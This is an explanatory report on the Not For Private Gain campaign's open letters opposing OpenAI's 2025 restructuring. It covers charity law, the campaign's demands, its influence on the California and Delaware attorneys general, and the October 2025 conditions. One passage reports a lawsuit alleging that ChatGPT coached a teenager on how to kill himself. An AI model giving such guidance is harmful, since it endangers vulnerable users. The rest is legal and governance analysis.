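# What the Not For Private Gain campaign achieved in its fight over OpenAI's restructuring

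## What did the campaign ask for, and why did it ask two attorneys general?

Not For Private Gain is a campaign of open letters about who controls OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. It began in April 2025, when a group of lawyers, academics and former OpenAI employees wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the states' chief law officers. Their first letter, Not for Private Gain (2025) (the April letter), asked the two officials to stop a restructuring in which a charity would hand control of the business to a for-profit company. The campaign sent a second letter in May. In October both offices let a changed restructuring go ahead on conditions, and the campaign responded with a statement in November. Its case was legal and rested mostly on OpenAI's unusual structure.

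### The 2019 structure and the plan to replace it

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity called OpenAI, Inc. (the nonprofit), which was renamed the OpenAI Foundation in October 2025. OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general that its founders thought a public charity was the most effective vehicle for their mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The mission has legal force because the nonprofit's articles of incorporation state it as the nonprofit's purpose. The articles also exclude "the private gain of any person", the phrase from which the campaign took its name. Donors gave $137 million in cash, according to OpenAI (2024), but by 2019 the organisation estimated that building AGI would cost around $10 billion, far more than it could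 raise in donations.

OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company that could take investors' money while the nonprofit's board kept control. That control was strong because the nonprofit wholly owned a manager entity with the power to govern the company, so its board did not have to act through shareholder votes. The company's operating agreement, a contract covering every investor and employee, put the duty to the mission and to the OpenAI Charter ahead of any obligation to make a profit. The campaign quoted that clause in its second letter, Not for Private Gain (2025, "the May letter"). The Charter, a short statement of OpenAI's principles, contains the stop-and-assist commitment, a promise that OpenAI will stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project with compatible values that comes close to AGI first.

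A profit cap limited investors' returns, and everything above the cap went to the nonprofit. The cap for the first round was 100 times the investment. In TechCrunch's example, someone who put in $10 million would reach the cap only after $1 billion in returns. Microsoft, a key investor, had no right to AGI, and the nonprofit would decide what to do with it.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed replacing its existing structure (the December 2024 plan). The company would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would receive shares in it, hire staff and do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI wanted the change so that it could raise more money. At the scale it now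 needed, investors wanted ordinary shares, and the existing structure did not let the board directly consider investors' interests. Fortune (2024) also expected changes to the limits on investors' returns and the exception for AGI. In its November statement, Not for Private Gain later described the plan as a typical PBC beside an entirely separate philanthropy with no explicit connection to AI safety.

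### Why charity law gives the two states a say

A charity must use its assets for its declared purpose and can't redirect them to a different good cause. The April letter draws this rule from California cases. In one of them, *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger*, the court considered whether a new use of a hospital's assets was consistent with the charity's purpose, not whether it was desirable.

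The campaign relied on *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), in which the Delaware Supreme Court wrote that those who control a charity have a "special duty" to further its purpose and protect its assets. The court said that an act that poses "a palpable and identifiable threat" to that purpose is *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the corporation's legal powers. It added in a footnote that even approval by disinterested directors would not make such an act binding.

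The case helps attorneys general less than these quotations suggest. Delaware's attorney general lost his challenge to a share swap in which the foundation's directors had interests on both sides. He wanted the court to apply the strict rules that bind trustees, but the Supreme Court of Delaware applied the more flexible rules of corporate law and found the swap fair. It also warned that courts cannot second-guess the wisdom of facially valid decisions by a charity's directors. The footnote that the campaign quoted puts the burden of proof on the attorney general when disinterested directors have approved a deal. If OpenAI had obtained such approval, Delaware would probably have had to prove a clear threat to the mission or to the charity's assets, not merely that the plan was unwise.

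Attorneys general enforce the duty because OpenAI's charity exists to benefit all of humanity, which cannot bring a lawsuit. In *Oberly*, Delaware's attorney general complained that beneficiaries had to depend on "the inclination and budget of a public official". The judges answered that Delaware law unambiguously makes the attorney general responsible for protecting them. A California statute likewise gives that state's attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts. The campaign wrote to both attorneys general because the nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with its charitable assets in California.

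Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, by contrast, a PBC's directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. They owe no duty to the people that benefit is meant for. A decision about the balance satisfies the law if it is informed and disinterested and at least one person of sound judgment would approve it. Only shareholders who own at least 2% of the shares can sue over the balance, though in a listed company shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less. OpenAI was unlisted and valued at $300 billion in spring 2025, so 2% meant roughly $6 billion of stock. A law text on Open Casebook, which is independent of the campaign, calls the balancing duty "a bit toothless".

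Page Hedley, one of the campaign's founders, explained why the mission-first clause in the operating agreement would not have been enough in *Page Hedley and Gad Weiss on OpenAI's Latest Corporate Governance Pivot*, a podcast episode from the legal site Lawfare (Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2025). The attorneys general could not have enforced the clause on its own. They could enforce the nonprofit's duties, and because the nonprofit's board managed the company, that authority extended to decisions about AI. If the board no longer managed the company, the attorneys general could still police how the charity spent its money and voted its shares, but not how OpenAI built and released AGI. The April letter therefore asked the two officials to protect their own jurisdiction as well as the public.

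The arrangement's practical value is open to doubt. Gad Weiss, a legal scholar at New York University who appeared alongside Hedley, pointed to November 2023, when the nonprofit's board fired chief executive Sam Altman and then backed down when employees and outside partners revolted. Weiss concluded that investors and Altman will hold some control of OpenAI whatever its governing documents provide. The April letter's signatories addressed this kind of objection, writing that if OpenAI breaks an enforceable commitment, the remedy is to enforce it.

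### The April letter

According to the newsletter Obsolete, the letter's three main authors were Hedley, a lawyer who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018; Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI; and Tyler Whitmer, the founder of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. They sent it on 17 April 2025 and published it on 23 April. They also shared it with the nonprofit's board (Goldman, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*).

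Thirty-five people and two organisations signed the letter. Ten of the people had worked at OpenAI, among them Scott Aaronson, Jacob Hilton and Daniel Kokotajlo. Three were Nobel laureates: the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz. The law professors may have mattered as much, since the letter was addressed to law officers. They included Lucian Bebchuk and Lawrence Lessig of Harvard, Katharina Pistor of Columbia, and Michael Dorff of UCLA, who has written a book on PBCs. Press accounts of the signatories differ. The Associated Press counted ten former employees, while Goldman left out Hedley and counted nine. SiliconANGLE's *Former OpenAI staff and AI experts ask Attorneys General to block for-profit* (2025) wrongly lists researchers who did not sign and four anonymous current employees who do not appear in the letter.

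The signatories wanted the attorneys general to investigate first, and they supplied thirteen questions. One was what had changed since May 2023, when Altman told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI's structure kept it focused on its mission. Another was who would have recourse if the new company acted in ways clearly harmful to humanity. They then asked the officials to block the plan and preserve six safeguards:

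1. The leaders of the entity trying to build AGI owe a fiduciary duty (a legal duty of loyalty) to the mission.
2. Every other goal, including profit and winning the race to AGI, ranks below the mission.
3. At a minimum, the attorneys general, directors and parties with a special interest can enforce that ranking in law.
4. Investors' profits stay capped, and the excess goes exclusively and directly to benefit humanity.
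5. OpenAI keeps the stop-and-assist commitment.
6. AGI, if OpenAI creates it, belongs to the nonprofit or to a similar entity whose sole responsibility is its responsible use for humanity's benefit.

OpenAI had already promised most of these things. The demands about the board went further, because the existing safeguards had not stopped management from trying to remove them. The signatories asked that any director found to have undermined the integrity of the restructuring decision be removed, and that a majority of directors have no personal interest in the company. They also asked that the board have the expertise, staff, budget and information to oversee a business with thousands of employees. The attorneys general, or an independent body they chose, would supervise the changes.

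The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition to Attorney General re OpenAI* (2025), from a separate coalition of California nonprofits that also opposed the plan, put more weight on price. It sought to secure the full value of the charity's assets and move them to an independent nonprofit. The April signatories thought fair value was the wrong question, because the nonprofit already controlled one of the few organisations that might build AGI and no sum could buy it comparable influence elsewhere. OpenAI was not even offering to spend the proceeds on making AGI safe. They asked the attorneys general to imagine a charity for the safe development of nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, to a for-profit company in 1943 so that it could pursue other good works. They also noted that OpenAI's plan exchanged the nonprofit's economic interest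 for shares and put no dollar value on control.

This argument is stronger for OpenAI than for the Kirby foundation in *Oberly*. The foundation had broad charitable purposes and lived off its investments, so it could trade one block of shares for another at a fair price without affecting its purpose. OpenAI's purpose concerns a single technology, and control over a leading developer of it is much harder to replace with a portfolio. The claim that no price could be enough is weaker. Garrison Lovely, who writes Obsolete and was otherwise sympathetic, offered the counterexample of a truly independent nonprofit with $150 billion and a mission to lobby for binding safeguards on advanced AI. Such a nonprofit, which nobody at OpenAI was proposing, might achieve more than control of one company, since rivals could overtake OpenAI if it slowed down for safety.

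OpenAI's main defence was that its structure put it at a disadvantage in attracting money and staff. Weiss told Frazier and colleagues that better terms for investors could make OpenAI a stronger competitor, and that society might gain from that. The signatories replied that this assumes humanity is better off if OpenAI reaches AGI before its rivals do. They doubted it, citing reports that OpenAI had rushed safety testing and broken a promise to give 20% of its computing power to a safety team. They thought OpenAI differed from its competitors mainly in the nonprofit's duty to humanity, which the plan would remove. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the restructuring would make the nonprofit stronger, and that Anthropic and xAI were PBCs too. The signatories wanted to hold OpenAI to the higher standard it had set for itself, but they did not claim that a commercial company could never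 build AGI responsibly.

### The May letter

On 5 May OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It still planned to turn the company into a PBC, and it confirmed that it would remove the profit caps. Hedley, Whitmer and Dorff responded in the May letter, together with Nathan Calvin of Encode AI and Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. They said the new plan might be a step in the right direction, but asked what "control" would mean. Because OpenAI had given few details, they assumed that the nonprofit would have enough votes to choose the PBC's board, and worked out what that would mean under ordinary Delaware law.

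They concluded that control by the nonprofit would make little difference. A controlling shareholder can elect directors, sometimes remove them, and accept or reject fundamental transactions, but it does not run the company. Directors whom the nonprofit elects also owe the same duty to balance profit and mission as directors whom investors elect. If the nonprofit fired directors for concluding that this duty required them to put profit ahead of the mission in some case, their successors would face the same facts under the same duty and might have to make the same choice. The attorneys general would be no better placed, since they can act only through the nonprofit.

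This was probably the campaign's most important argument, because it moved the dispute from who holds the votes to what the directors must do with their power. The argument may overstate how often directors would be forced to choose profit. The Delaware Code protects almost any informed and disinterested judgment about the balance, so directors who cared about the mission could often put it first without much legal risk. But the default rules would not require them to, and nobody acting for the public could sue if they did not.

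The five authors therefore asked for mission priority, a legal duty to put the mission ahead of profit. They wanted the PBC's certificate of incorporation to state that its officers and directors owe their primary fiduciary duty to the mission and the Charter, and that all other interests, including the shareholders', are subordinate. They wanted this wording to be at least as strong as the old operating agreement's. They proposed two ways to make the duty enforceable. OpenAI could give the nonprofit, by contract, at least the powers the nonprofit already held, starting with the power to fire the PBC's executives and directors, and protect those powers from amendment or dilution. Or it could write into the certificate another enforcement regime at least as independent and robust as the attorneys general's oversight. Delaware lets companies put a wide range of provisions in their certificates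 if these do not conflict with state law. But the PBC statute requires directors to balance competing interests, so a mission-priority clause would have needed careful drafting.

The campaign's May requests left out two of its April demands, the profit caps and the ownership of AGI, though the campaign insisted that abandoning them could transfer extraordinary wealth and power from the public to investors. The stop-and-assist commitment survived indirectly, because the Charter contains it. The campaign had good reason to put mission priority first, since caps without it would have left decisions about how to build and release AGI to directors who must weigh shareholders' returns. But the choice was expensive, because the requested changes would not have preserved the nonprofit's claim to the value above the caps. In 2019 OpenAI had expected that success would create "orders of magnitude more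 value" than it would owe investors and staff.

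## How far did the campaign shape the attorneys general's scrutiny and OpenAI's decision to keep nonprofit control?

When the April letter arrived, both attorneys general had been examining OpenAI's plans for months, and other critics were already urging them to act. The campaign can't have started the scrutiny. Whether it changed what the officials demanded, or helped bring about OpenAI's reversal on 5 May 2025, is harder to establish, because they negotiated with the company in private. The public sequence of events was as follows:

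- After OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, the consumer group Public Citizen repeatedly wrote to both attorneys general to ask for an investigation, according to CalMatters (2025).
- California's investigation began around April 2024, if Attorney General Rob Bonta counted correctly in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). He said in October 2025 that it had run for a year and a half.
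- On 9 October 2024 Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review, a date that comes from the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).
- On 6 December 2024 Bonta's office wrote to OpenAI with questions about its plan, and on 27 December OpenAI published the plan.
- By 2 January 2025 Jennings had disclosed her investigation in a brief to the federal court hearing Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, as reported in Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025). Musk co-founded OpenAI and now had a rival company, xAI.
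- In February 2025 Musk bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit. OpenAI's lawyers later called this a sham in OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025).
- Between 9 and 17 April 2025 a coalition of charities petitioned Bonta, former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief in Musk's case, and the campaign sent its April letter.
- On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The campaign sent the May letter on 12 May.
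- In August OpenAI served subpoenas on critics, and in September both attorneys general raised concerns with the company about safety.
- On 28 October 2025 the two offices let the revised restructuring go ahead.

### Opening the scrutiny

Jennings wrote to OpenAI in October 2024 because journalists had reported that it might convert to a for-profit company, and she asked to review any deal before it closed, according to Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024). It is less certain when Bonta's scrutiny began, since Reuters did not report the plan to move control away from the nonprofit until September 2024, but his office's December letter still came four months before the campaign's. In that letter, Deputy Attorney General Christopher Lamerdin cited the clause in OpenAI's articles that irrevocably dedicates its assets to charity, and asked what those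 assets were worth. This timeline fits what OpenAI told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) and other outlets in October 2025, that it had been in dialogue with both offices for "nearly a year".

Public Citizen has a better claim than the campaign to have prompted the investigations, although neither attorney general has publicly credited the group and Jennings gave a different reason for acting. Its co-president, Robert Weissman, argued that OpenAI had stopped operating as a nonprofit and should lose that status. He wanted any for-profit company that took control to pay a fully independent charity a premium, which he estimated in October 2024 at $30 billion or more. He cited the precedent of Blue Cross of California, a health insurer that gave two foundations more than $3 billion in stock after moving assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s.

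The people behind the campaign were involved before the April letter. Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2024), which Whitmer signed on the day OpenAI published its plan, asked to submit outside arguments in Musk's case. Encode is the advocacy group that later co-wrote the letters. In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast episode recorded on 4 November 2025, the host Rob Wiblin said that Whitmer's organisation had spent the past year making submissions to both attorneys general. Some of these may have reached the officials well before April, but Jennings had opened her review by then, and Bonta probably had too. Whitmer said in the same interview that a year earlier it had been unclear whether the attorneys general were paying attention, though Axios had reported Jennings's letter on 30 October 2024. The campaign therefore deserves no credit for starting the scrutiny.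 Whitmer did not claim any, and he cited Jennings's court brief as a sign that her office was already watching.

### The reversal of May 2025

OpenAI reversed course 18 days after the campaign sent the April letter and 12 days after the letter was published. The board chair, Bret Taylor, said in OpenAI's announcement that the directors had decided after hearing from "civic leaders" and holding a "constructive dialogue" with both attorneys general's offices. The Delaware Department of Justice described its own part more forcefully, saying that the change followed "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. OpenAI had reason to flatter the officials whose approval it needed, and the officials had reason to take credit, but both sides agree that the two offices played a part.

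The "civic leaders" were probably not the campaign's authors. On 15 May OpenAI's lawyers wrote to Bonta about the "civic and nonprofit leaders" who had filed the charities' petition. In April the company had also appointed a commission, whose members included the labour organiser Dolores Huerta, to advise the nonprofit and consult community groups. The lawyers' thirteen-page letter discussed the petition, Musk's bid and the former employees' brief, but not the campaign. The omission isn't strong evidence, because the lawyers were answering the petition, but it means that nothing OpenAI published at the time ties its decision to the April letter.

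The two attorneys general had leverage of their own. OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of the existing structure, and that the investments it did secure depended on changing that structure soon. Axios had reported that investors could ask for their money back if the conversion did not happen within two years. A court fight with either state could have used up much of that time. OpenAI could avoid that fight by giving the officials the concession they cared about most, if investors would accept it.

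Musk's takeover bid gave OpenAI a separate reason to keep the nonprofit in charge. In a footnote to the May letter, Not For Private Gain (2025) cited a Financial Times report of 17 February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit in the new company, which the newspaper suggested might help fend off an unsolicited takeover. OpenAI was therefore considering a stronger role for the nonprofit two months before the April letter, for reasons unrelated to the mission. The report doesn't show that OpenAI had already decided on full voting control, since rights designed to block a takeover could be much narrower than the power to appoint every director.

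Keeping the nonprofit in control also helped OpenAI answer critics who were arguing about price. If the nonprofit gave up control, someone would have to value it, and Weissman's estimate and Musk's bid both implied very large sums. After OpenAI reversed course, its lawyers could tell Bonta that control was not changing hands. On that basis they argued that Musk's bid was irrelevant, that comparisons with the health-care conversions of the 1990s failed, and that there was no reason to value the charity's assets as if it were selling control. Being able to argue this probably made the new plan considerably more attractive to OpenAI. If so, the people who had demanded a high price for control helped persuade OpenAI to leave it with the nonprofit, although most of them had not wanted that outcome.

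Musk's lawsuit put the restructuring at further risk. The judge refused to block it before trial but moved the trial forward so that the court could hear the case before OpenAI was likely to finish. The former employees tried to file a brief supporting Musk's side, which described how OpenAI had used its nonprofit structure to recruit staff. The judge rejected the brief because it made factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions. OpenAI's lawyers nevertheless quoted it to Bonta in May, including its description of nonprofit control as a "fundamental safeguard", a line that would have undermined OpenAI's earlier plan to remove that control.

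In April, Bonta's office refused to let Musk sue on the state's behalf, though it continued its own investigation. Musk's lawyer responded by citing the charities and former employees as proof that people across the political spectrum objected to the plan (Reuters, via Fidelity, *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). The wider opposition may have mattered because an attorney general who acted only on a rival businessman's complaint could look like an instrument of that rival. The law professors and Nobel laureates who signed the April letter made that charge harder to sustain. Fortune (2025) interpreted OpenAI's reversal as an attempt to shake off regulators, safety advocates, competitors and Musk all at once.

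OpenAI seems to have given up little at the time by making the concession. Taylor called the new arrangement "extremely close" to the existing one, and Altman said that investors were happy to keep funding the company, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*. The campaign did not regard the concession as a victory either. Hedley told Frazier (2025), in *Why OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, that it had "little impact" on the concerns in the April letter. Whitmer told Wiblin (2025), in *Don’t believe OpenAI’s “nonprofit” spin*, that the press was wrong to call it a big shift. If they were right, causing the reversal single-handedly would be a smaller achievement than helping to bring about what the two offices later added to it.

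The April letter may well have strengthened the attorneys general's position in the last weeks before the announcement, but it is unlikely to have been decisive. Talks had been under way for months, OpenAI had financial and legal reasons to change the plan, and stronger voting rights for the nonprofit were under discussion by February. The most direct known cause of the decision is pressure from the two attorneys general, while Musk and the charities made the original plan harder to defend.

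### Directing the scrutiny

The case for the campaign's influence is stronger after May. On 15 May, OpenAI's lawyers wrote to Bonta that the new PBC's directors would follow Delaware's default balancing rule. By October, the two offices had required those directors to consider only the mission when deciding on safety and security. OpenAI had given way on exactly the problem the campaign identified in the May letter, and had done so through the PBC's certificate of incorporation, as the campaign had proposed.

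The other prominent critics wanted different things. LAist's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* describes how EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, wanted OpenAI's assets to go to an independent nonprofit. Public Citizen wanted a premium for control, and Musk wanted to stop the conversion. Those demands would have broken up the enterprise, raised its costs or ended the deal. The campaign's May request was much easier for a regulator to adopt because it let OpenAI simplify its finances while binding the new directors to the mission. The coalition had more member groups and received a long reply from OpenAI's lawyers, yet it won almost nothing it had asked for. One of its members, Orson Aguilar of the advocacy group LatinoProsperity, said after the October deal that nothing meaningful had changed.

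Several other conditions resemble the campaign's requests, but they are weaker evidence of its influence. The campaign sought to preserve the OpenAI Charter in both April and May, and the offices required the PBC to adopt it. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) quotes a lawyer in Jennings's office who called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". This shows that the office cared about the Charter, but it doesn't show where the idea of requiring it came from, since the Charter was OpenAI's own document. The campaign also asked that the nonprofit be able to fire the PBC's directors. OpenAI's lawyers confirmed that power on 15 May, three days after the campaign sent its letter, and a company spokesperson had promised it by then, so OpenAI had probably already decided to grant it.

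The two offices could also have arrived at mission priority on their own, since their lawyers only had to compare OpenAI's operating agreement with the Delaware statute. Jennings had hired independent counsel and the investment bank Moelis, and her department said that from the start of her review she had focused on keeping shareholders' interests from diluting the safety mission. But the department said this only after the deal was done, when it would naturally have described her aims to match what she had won.

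The final condition suggests that the officials' own priorities mattered too. The campaign wanted the mission to come first in every decision, but the attorneys general limited this duty to safety and security. They tied it to the nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee, which the campaign's lists of requests did not mention. Safety had become more urgent for them during the negotiations. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, alleged in a lawsuit that ChatGPT had coached him on how to kill himself, and the next month both attorneys general raised their safety concerns with OpenAI. The campaign may have supplied the legal mechanism, but events outside the campaign probably helped lead the officials to insist on using it for safety.

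Whitmer noticed that one of the agreements used the word "primacy", which he called non-standard and which the campaign had used in its advocacy, and he wondered whether the officials had been paying attention. This is very weak evidence of the campaign's influence, because anyone reviewing OpenAI's structure would have come across the word anyway. As the May letter itself records, OpenAI said on its website in 2023 that the "primacy of the mission above all" was written into the operating agreement.

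Whitmer told 80,000 Hours that the campaign's members saw themselves as "adjunct helpers" to the attorneys general's staff, who could demand internal documents but had many other cases. The campaigners tried to save the staff work and to explain what ordinary questions about boards and shares meant for a company trying to build AGI. The staff did not have to believe that AGI was coming, only to recognise that OpenAI's founders had believed it and had designed the charity accordingly. Whitmer also thought that public support had put "wind at their back" as the officials took on a wealthy opponent. It is plausible that the campaign helped both by assisting the staff and by building public support. The evidence fits the first best, because the campaign's main contribution in May was a legal analysis that a busy office could use. But Whitmer was describing the value of his own work, and neither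 attorney general's October statement mentions the campaign.

OpenAI knew who the campaign's authors were. In August 2025 it served two subpoenas on Nathan Calvin, a co-author of the May letter, one addressed to Encode and one to him personally, according to Krietzberg (2025) in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*. Whitmer's organisation also received one, The Verge reported in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) counts both organisations among at least seven critical nonprofits that OpenAI subpoenaed in connection with Musk's lawsuit. The Decoder reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told critics the company was looking for conflicts of interest and ties to competitors, and that Encode had taken Musk's side early in the case. Encode's December 2024 motion lends that explanation some support.

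Calvin denied that Musk had funded Encode or been involved with it, and objected that OpenAI had also demanded private messages with legislators, students and former employees. In his account, which the blogger thezvi reprinted in *OpenAI #15*, he called the subpoenas intimidation over a California AI bill that Encode supported. The subpoenas show that OpenAI thought these critics were worth investigating, whatever its motive. But they are poor evidence that the campaign influenced the attorneys general, since OpenAI also pursued groups outside the campaign and Calvin linked his own subpoena to the California bill.

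Whitmer felt that the outside pressure had made a large difference, but conceded that nobody may ever know how large. The attorneys general's internal papers might reduce that uncertainty by showing who first proposed the rule on directors' duties and when. Judging by the public record, the campaign probably helped direct the negotiations towards those duties, because it argued for the rule in detail before the officials secured it, and no other prominent critic was asking for it. But this does not show that Jennings and Bonta would have accepted ordinary balancing without the campaign.

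## Which demands were met, and which were not?

The 2025 outcome ended OpenAI's December 2024 plan and partly met most of the campaign's other demands, but it did not preserve the profit cap or the nonprofit's ownership of AGI. The attorneys general set out their conditions in two nearly parallel documents. Bonta's office signed a memorandum of understanding with the nonprofit, dated 27 October (California Department of Justice, 2025), and Jennings issued her statement of no objection a day later. OpenAI wrote the central rule on directors' duties into the PBC's certificate of incorporation, its founding document, which is public and hard to change.

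| Demand | Result | Terms in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the December 2024 plan | Met | The nonprofit keeps formal control of the business |
| Leaders put the mission ahead of profit and every other goal | Partly met | PBC directors consider only the mission on safety and security, and balance interests on everything else |
| Attorneys general, directors and parties with a special interest can enforce that duty | Partly met | The attorneys general can enforce the agreements and the nonprofit directors' duties; parties with a special interest gain no new rights |
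| The nonprofit has at least its old powers | Partly met | It appoints PBC directors, can remove them and can halt releases, but no longer manages the company |
| Nobody can amend or dilute those powers | Mostly met | Major changes need the nonprofit's written approval |
| Most directors have no personal interest in the company | Partly met | Most PBC directors must be independent, in the PBC board's own judgment |
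| The board has expertise, staff, budget and information | Partly met | The PBC must supply reasonable staff and resources free of charge; there is no rule on expertise |
| Directors who undermined the restructuring decision leave | Not met | No such condition |
| The attorneys general or an independent body supervise the changes | Mostly met | Regular meetings, and 21 days' notice of major changes |
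| OpenAI keeps the stop-and-assist commitment | Partly met | The PBC publishes the Charter as its principles, but the commitment is not in the certificate |
| Investors' profits stay capped | Not met | The nonprofit gets a 26% stake and a warrant instead |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Not met | The PBC can sell AGI, and Microsoft has rights to the technology until 2032 |

### Mission priority, for safety and security only

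On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The new rule is stricter on these issues than the operating agreement's ranking of mission above profit, which Not For Private Gain (2025) had asked OpenAI to match in the May letter. The ranking lets directors consider lost revenue when the mission doesn't settle a matter, which the new rule forbids. Delaware's PBC statute requires directors to balance interests, so the rule relies on section 141(a) of the state's general corporation law, which lets a certificate of incorporation change how a company is run.

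Outside safety and security, the directors still balance the mission against other interests. Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule does not explicitly cover lobbying, where a company's commercial interests may conflict with the mission. The rule probably leaves out other important questions too. The mission is for AGI to benefit all of humanity, which depends partly on who can use it, what they pay and who receives the profits, and none of these is obviously a safety question. The agreements barely define "safety and security" except to include whatever the Safety and Security Committee does in that role, so how much the rule covers could depend on how assertive the committee is.

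The stop-and-assist commitment is weaker still. California's memorandum requires the PBC only to "publish" the Charter, which it describes as the principles the PBC will use to carry out the mission. The Delaware Department of Justice described the condition more strongly, as requiring the PBC to use those principles. The campaign welcomed this but pointed out that the commitment would legally bind the PBC only if it were in the certificate. One could argue that abandoning a dangerous race is a safety decision, so the directors could not consider investors' losses, but neither office said this explicitly.

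### What remained of nonprofit control

Before the restructuring, the nonprofit's board managed the company. The nonprofit now acts mainly through a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors. It can also remove them, but so can shareholders by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. The campaign objected that investors could use this power against directors they thought too devoted to the mission. That would be difficult at first, because if the nonprofit voted its 26% against a removal, holders of about 90% of the other shares would have to vote for it.

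The nonprofit's most direct power over AI is held by the committee. Its members can require safety measures, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The PBC must also sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. The committee could already halt releases, so the attorneys general preserved this power and made it harder to remove. A September 2024 board resolution sets out the committee's full authority, but OpenAI has not published it. 80,000 Hours counted four part-time members and no permanent staff in November 2025, and Whitmer worried that the members would lack the courage to block a product worth billions. The committee's chair has since testified that two formal requests for delay were made.

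All these powers depend on the nonprofit's directors, and seven of the eight also sat on the PBC's board when the deal closed. The exception was the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI's *Our structure* defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". The conditions required only one more director to leave the PBC's board within a year. The campaign warned that if directors serving on both boards were loyal mainly to the PBC, the power to fire PBC directors would be "effectively meaningless". Those directors would have to use it against themselves. The attorneys general required annual training on the two sets of duties, but the PBC's chief compliance officer helps give it. OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters asked for details of safeguards for the nonprofit's independence.

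The rule on independent directors has a similar weakness. Independent directors can't be employees or managers, or have a relationship that would compromise their judgment, but the PBC's board decides which relationships count as compromising. The campaign had asked for a majority with no direct or indirect personal interest in the company. OpenAI counts directors Bret Taylor and Adam D'Angelo as independent, but Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out that Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and that D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer.

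### Enforcement by the attorneys general

The attorneys general now have narrower but more detailed oversight of OpenAI. Their authority over the charity used to extend to every decision the company made. It now covers only the nonprofit's use of its remaining powers and OpenAI's compliance with the agreements. In return, Bonta's office can meet members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year and senior PBC staff every quarter. The PBC must report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Disputes over California's memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

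The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, a material cut in its Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. Bonta can hire experts to review a proposed change at the nonprofit's expense. But the memorandum gives him no veto, so to stop a change he would have to persuade OpenAI or go to court.

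The protections also work better against investors than against the nonprofit's own board. The PBC needs the board's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or create most new kinds of voting shares. But the memorandum lets the board decide whether to give up its Class N shares, and its control with them, though the directors' duty to the mission would limit that choice.

Whitmer also thought shareholders with at least 2% of the stock would have a better chance of winning a lawsuit over a decision that put profit ahead of safety, because the safety rule is now in the certificate. Microsoft and the nonprofit both own enough stock to sue. But Microsoft has little financial reason to do so, and most of the nonprofit's directors would be suing a board they sit on.

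### The profit cap and its replacement

The nonprofit exchanged its claim to everything above the cap for ordinary shares worth about $130 billion, or 26% of the company. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. In January 2025, press reports had put the nonprofit stake then under discussion at about $30 billion. Whether the exchange was fair depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes.

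Suppose that everyone with capped returns can claim a total of C, and that the company is worth V. Under the old structure, the nonprofit would receive about V − C once V exceeded C. Under the new one, it has 0.26V, not counting the warrant. The two amounts are equal when V − C = 0.26V, or V = C/0.74. If C were $1 trillion, a figure invented for illustration, the break-even point would be about $1.35 trillion.

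| Value of the company (invented example, C = $1 trillion) | Nonprofit's share, old structure | Nonprofit's share, new structure before the warrant |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | about $0 | $0.13 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The nonprofit therefore traded a claim that paid only if OpenAI succeeded enormously for one that pays whatever the company is worth. The new claim is safer, but it may be worth much less to a charity that expected AGI to create enormous wealth. If the only possible outcomes in the example were $0.5 trillion and $10 trillion, the old claim would be worth more on average as long as the chance of $10 trillion was above about 2%.

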